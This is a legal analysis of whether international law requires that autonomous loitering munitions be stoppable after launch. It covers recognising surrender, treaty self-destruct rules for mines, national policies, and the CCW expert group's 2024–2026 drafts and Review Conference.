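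Such instructions cover only what people foresaw and what the sensors can detect. A limit of one civilian death would not protect the lorry's driver, because the software would not count the driver as a civilian. Ford claims that programming is a form of control, but he also writes that a user cannot exert control over a weapon that is out of communication. These claims can be reconciled, since a program carries out decisions that people made earlier, but nobody can make a new decision during the search without a link.

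### Surrender after release

Limits on time and area can keep a weapon away from civilians, but enemy soldiers are already in the search area and may surrender. Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on anyone whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as having surrendered.

*Twenty Seconds to Comply* (Sparrow 2015) argues that it can be ethical to use a weapon that cannot reliably recognise surrender if its targets have only a limited time to surrender between launch and impact. Sparrow, a philosopher, expects highly autonomous weapons and those with a long delay before impact to remain controversial until they can recognise surrender reliably. His argument is ethical rather than legal, but it helps explain why the comparison with a shell fails. A soldier has at most a minute to surrender while a shell is in the air, whereas a whole platoon could decide to surrender,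 lay down its weapons and walk into the open during a two-hour search.

Recognising surrender is difficult even for people, because there is no single agreed signal. According to the ICRC, Belgium and France treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a wish to negotiate. To a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle may look much like one about to raise it. A wounded soldier may be unable to signal at all. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) includes autonomous weapons' inability to recognise surrender among the critics' objections, but regards modern autonomous weapons as a step towards less brutal warfare.

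A munition that targets only vehicles can still hit people who are surrendering. If the crew of an air-defence vehicle climbed out and stood beside it with their hands up, the munition would still match the vehicle to its target profile. A crew targeted by the Harpy can make it break off by switching off their radar, but doing so does not mean they have surrendered, since they may be hiding and use the radar again an hour later.

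The ICRC warns that attacking people with weapons that cannot recognise surrender or injury could, in some circumstances, violate the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors. It considers the danger greatest with swarms, which could strike many people who were already out of the fight. Schmitt and Thurnher argue that a similar objection does not justify banning the weapons, because the law already forbids attacking people who have surrendered. They also suggest that an uncrewed weapon could hold its fire until someone shot at it. That would give soldiers more time to surrender, and those who had stopped shooting would be safer even if the weapon did not recognise their surrender.

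The ICRC's argument from the choice of weapon rests on a rule that protects only civilians, so it does not oblige a commander to choose a linked munition for the sake of enemy soldiers who might surrender. The ban on attacking people who have surrendered still applies, and it covers surrenders that an attacker should have recognised. If a garrison has been radioing since dawn that it wants to surrender, a commander who sends an unlinked munition to search for its soldiers cannot defend the attack by saying that the munition could not detect their raised hands.

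## What governments have required and agreed

Governments have made rules since 1907 for weapons that stay active after their users can no longer control them. The older treaties mostly require a device that automatically makes the weapon harmless. None of the rules in the table requires that a person be able to stop a particular strike.

### Mines, torpedoes and submunitions

| Weapon | Treaty | When it has to become harmless |
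|---|---|---|
| Unanchored contact mine at sea | Hague, 1907 | At most one hour after the person who laid it loses control of it |
| Anchored contact mine at sea | Hague, 1907 | As soon as it breaks loose |
| Torpedo | Hague, 1907 | When it has missed |
| Anti-personnel mine scattered by aircraft or artillery | CCW amended mines protocol, 1996 | At least 90% destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than 1 in 1,000 still work after 120 days |
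| Anti-vehicle mine scattered the same way | CCW amended mines protocol, 1996 | When it no longer serves its military purpose, "to the extent feasible" |
| Submunition that detects its own target | Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | No period given, but it needs electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation |

An hour is short for a drifting mine, which could otherwise threaten merchant ships for months, but it would be long for a loitering munition. If the munition over the farmland lost its link at launch and were allowed to stay armed for an hour, it would still be armed when the lorry arrived forty minutes later.

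The 1907 convention also required belligerents to do their utmost to make anchored mines harmless within a limited time. Once they stopped watching a minefield, they had to announce the danger zone to shipping as soon as military needs allowed, and it was then up to ships' captains to stay away.

The 1996 figures describe a safeguard with two stages. If an aircraft scatters 10,000 anti-personnel mines, up to 1,000 are allowed to fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. The backup is self-deactivation, in which an essential part such as a battery runs down permanently. After 120 days, no more than 10 of the 10,000 mines may still work. If 1,000 mines failed to self-destruct, the backup would therefore have to disable at least 990 of them.

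The protocol lets an army omit these timed mechanisms from anti-personnel mines laid by hand if it marks and fences the area and has soldiers monitor it. The soldiers are there to keep civilians out, but they cannot stop a mine from exploding under someone who gets in.

The protocol sets no deadline in days for scattered anti-vehicle mines. It calls for a backup that takes effect when the mine no longer serves its military purpose. The ICRC uses nearly the same words for the backup it wants in autonomous weapons that nobody can interrupt.

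The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts a sensor-guided weapon from its ban only if the weapon carries fewer than ten submunitions and each one weighs more than four kilograms, is built to engage a single target, and has electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation mechanisms. A shell carrying two such submunitions can make at most two mistaken strikes. The convention does not specify how reliably a submunition must distinguish a tank from a lorry, and exempt weapons are still subject to the ordinary rules on attacks. The United States, Russia and China have not joined the convention.

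In all three treaties, the device switches the weapon off so that a soldier doesn't have to return to do it. It does not check the target, so a scattered mine that functions perfectly will still kill whoever steps on it on the third day.

### National policies

The American directive on autonomous weapons, number 3000.09, comes closer to requiring that someone can stop the weapon, but does not quite require it. Its 2023 version requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". As in the 2012 version, a weapon that cannot carry out an engagement as intended must end it or seek an operator's input. The 2012 version applied this rule to the time the commander and operator had intended, and the 2023 version adds the geographic area and other constraints. A munition with no link to an operator can comply by ending the engagement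 itself.

The directive also defines a class of "operator-supervised" weapons, whose operators can "intervene and terminate engagements" before unacceptable damage occurs, even if the weapon malfunctions. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and that fire only at objects, don't need a special review by senior officials. Most other autonomous weapons need that review before development and again before fielding. The Pentagon can therefore approve a weapon that nobody can stop, but approval takes more work.

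Two other provisions concern switching a weapon off. The controls must give trained operators clear procedures to "activate and deactivate system functions". Where a weapon uses artificial intelligence, the directive also applies the Pentagon's AI principles, which call for an ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The wording does not make clear whether a person must do this. The advisory board that proposed the principle in 2019 wrote "human or automated" disengagement, so a safeguard inside the munition might be enough.

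The Pentagon made these rules for itself and can rewrite them. In the defence act for 2024, Congress required it to report any change to the directive within 30 days, but not to ask permission.

British policy is less strict about supervision. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a 2022 Ministry of Defence paper, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This could mean supervising the system in real time or setting its operating limits beforehand. The paper's example is a ship that may have to fire on incoming hypersonic missiles faster than a person could react. The need for speed is a strong reason to rely on preset limits for a ship's gun and a much weaker one for a munition that searches farmland for two hours, but the policy allows either form of involvement in both cases.

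China has treated the inability to stop an autonomous weapon as one reason governments should ban it. A working paper that China submitted to the CCW expert group in 2022 lists five features of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, one of which is that nobody can terminate the weapon once it has started. The others are that it is lethal, that no human intervenes at any point during the task, that it kills regardless of conditions and targets, and that it evolves by learning.

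The natural reading is that a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, in which case the ban would cover very little. It would not cover the munition over the farmland, even if that munition had no link to an operator, because it looks only for air-defence vehicles and does not learn in flight. Adding an off switch would also exempt a weapon, whether or not anyone could use the switch in time.

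### The rolling text

From 2024 the CCW expert group worked on a "rolling text", a draft of elements for a possible instrument that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round of talks. The group's mandate was to formulate these elements without prejudging the nature of the instrument and "by consensus" (United Nations, 2025), so any one government could keep a sentence out by objecting to it.

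The early wording on human control, dated 8 November 2024, was fairly strict. It prohibited the use of these weapons without "context-appropriate" human judgement and control, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The term "context-appropriate" left room for disagreement about when people must exercise that control. In 2025 the chair asked whether they could sometimes do so indirectly, before the weapon selects and engages a target, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. If so, a careful launch decision might be enough.

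By December 2025 the prohibition had become a statement that such judgement and control "is needed", followed by measures that states "should" take. In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the measure closest to a stop button is that states should ensure the weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate self-destruct" or similar mechanisms.

The "and/or" matters most, because a munition with a timer and no radio satisfies the wording. "In a timely manner" could mean before a mistaken strike, or merely before the munition becomes a danger to people returning to their fields. The sentence also doesn't specify who deactivates the munition.

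Two other measures in the same version restrict what the weapon may do alone. States should limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements to keep the weapon's effects predictable and under control, and should confine the weapon to a defined perimeter. The commander in the farmland example could meet all four limits by setting a two-hour search of 20 square kilometres for one type of vehicle, with a single strike. The commander would still have to be able to anticipate the effects, which is difficult if lorries use the road. The December text therefore puts more weight on the decision to launch than on later supervision.

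One delegation wanted to return to something like the older rule and prohibit weapons that do not allow such control, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists one more rolling text, dated 5 June 2026, and a draft final report circulated on 7 July. Paragraph 36 of the draft report dealt with human control. During the last session, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged governments to keep the paragraph's main components, including restrictions on targets, time, space and the number of engagements, and "the ability to deactivate or neutralize" the weapon. The ICRC also wanted to keep them, and its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the paragraph's measures practical guidance whose level of detail "must not be lost".

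But the July draft had dropped a limit that the ICRC considered necessary. The limit would have confined autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships, because the legal status of these targets is unlikely to change before the strike. It would not have protected the lorry, since the commander in that case was already targeting only air-defence vehicles.

In the December text, this limit had restricted the weapons to "military objects", which is not a standard term. If the term meant any lawful target, the limit added nothing to existing law.

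### The last week of drafting

The group had five days at the end of August and the start of September 2026 to agree on a report. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a meeting transcript, the chair explained that he had dropped one paragraph from his draft of 3 September because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked watering down existing obligations. Austria regretted the loss and said that the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other things.

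The group adopted its report by consensus the next day. A few days later, at a meeting to prepare the Review Conference, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The July wording on deactivation may therefore differ from the wording that governments accepted. The chair told the same meeting that the report requires control and human judgement and specifies how people exercise them.

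The adopted report's definition, which Sari quotes in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), is clearer. It covers a combination of weapons and other components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operating the system, in a way that results in loss of life. The June version described the components as "functionally integrated", and Sari thinks the looser final wording could cover parts of a sensor network that have only the potential to feed data to a weapon.

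The definition depends on what the system can do, so it still covers a weapon if a supervisor can intervene. A manufacturer could not keep a weapon outside a future instrument by adding an abort button, though it might be able to under China's 2022 proposal.

Several governments gave the text little legal weight. During the discussion of the draft, France said that it was not a treaty, and Portugal said that the group was neither codifying nor developing international law. According to the United Nations, Turkey went furthest, stating shortly before the adoption that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey also said that accepting the text did not mean recognising settled rules of customary law.

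Turkey's statement is compatible with a duty to keep a link open when feasible, since intermittent supervision is not constant control. But it would be hard to argue that the report obliges a Turkish commander to have such a link.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The group recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference endorse the group's elements and decide by consensus how to continue the work. The conference met in Geneva in November, and the main dispute was whether to start negotiating a binding treaty.

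In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, and a year later the number had grown to over 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The original 42, listed in a joint paper published by the United Nations (2025), include France, Germany and Pakistan but not the United States, Russia, China, Britain, India or Israel.

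At the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a treaty. They wanted to complete negotiations within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

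Austria had given its reasons in September. It wanted legal clarity and feared that many different national interpretations would undermine the law. It also said another mandate merely to deliberate would settle nothing. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that failing to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

Russia had told the same September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. It held that existing law applies fully to these weapons and that they can reduce harm to civilians. Russia called human control an important element in complying with the law, but wanted each state to choose the forms and methods of that control. Under this approach, a state could decide that programming the munition before launch is enough control.

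The United States also opposed new binding rules. It preferred voluntary norms, according to Jurist, a legal news service. *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026) had reported in March that both countries considered existing law sufficient. One voluntary norm, the political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023, recommends safeguards such as the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. More than 50 states have endorsed the declaration, but it is not legally binding.

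The conference ended before dawn on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The expert group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, again by consensus, and governments will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. Accounts differ over who was responsible for the lack of a treaty mandate. Bot Mutiny mentions Russian objections, while Jurist and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also name the United States. Switzerland, which presided, called the result a significant step forward because the consensus rule had made a treaty mandate impossible. The ICRC regretted that there was no clear and immediate mandate.

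Governments have agreed to keep drafting, and any of the convention's 128 parties can still block a requirement that a person be able to stop the weapon. Even if none does, the requirement may end up in a document with no legal force.

### What this practice can prove about the law

State practice can affect existing law in two main ways. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the way parties apply a treaty helps interpret it if their conduct shows they agree on its meaning. A general practice becomes customary law only if states follow it because they believe the law requires it. In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases of 1969, the International Court of Justice explained that states regularly perform some acts only out of courtesy, convenience or tradition.

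An abort function has many non-legal uses. It can help a crew avoid friendly fire like that from Patriot batteries in 2003. It can also save an expensive munition when the target turns out to be a wreck, and spare a government the embarrassment of a strike its own operator could see was wrong. An army would want the function even if Article 57 did not exist, so the fact that many armies have it is weak evidence of what they think the law requires.

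The American directive is written as policy, to reduce the chance and the consequences of unintended engagements. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon, but not the legal review. The Pentagon thus separates its own policy from what it believes the law requires, and its provisions on terminating engagements appear in a policy document.

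Better evidence would be a military manual that required an abort capability because of the duty to cancel an attack, a formal protest that another state had broken the law by launching a munition that lacked one, or a government that publicly said it had recalled such munitions on its lawyers' advice. The policies described above provide no such evidence.

The expert group's report is also weak evidence, even though the group adopted it by consensus. It might have counted as an agreement on how to read Additional Protocol I if the parties to the Protocol had intended it as one. But the group works under a different treaty with different members, and Turkey expressly denied that the text changed anyone's obligations.

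The same caution applies to evidence on the other side. States have bought the Harpy, which needs no operator once launched, and few have objected publicly. They may think the law never requires a link to an operator, or that a weapon which attacks only radar transmitters is lawful in most places where anyone would use it. They may also not know how others use it. The detailed rules for mines are also ambiguous. A lawyer could argue that governments wrote them because the general law did not require the mechanisms they specify, or that governments were spelling out what taking precautions means for one kind of weapon.

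Policies on abort functions are much more useful as evidence of what is feasible. An army that fits a link to most of its loitering munitions and trains crews to call off attacks will struggle to argue that using a stoppable munition was not practically possible. It would have to explain why the unit involved had to use one without a link that day.
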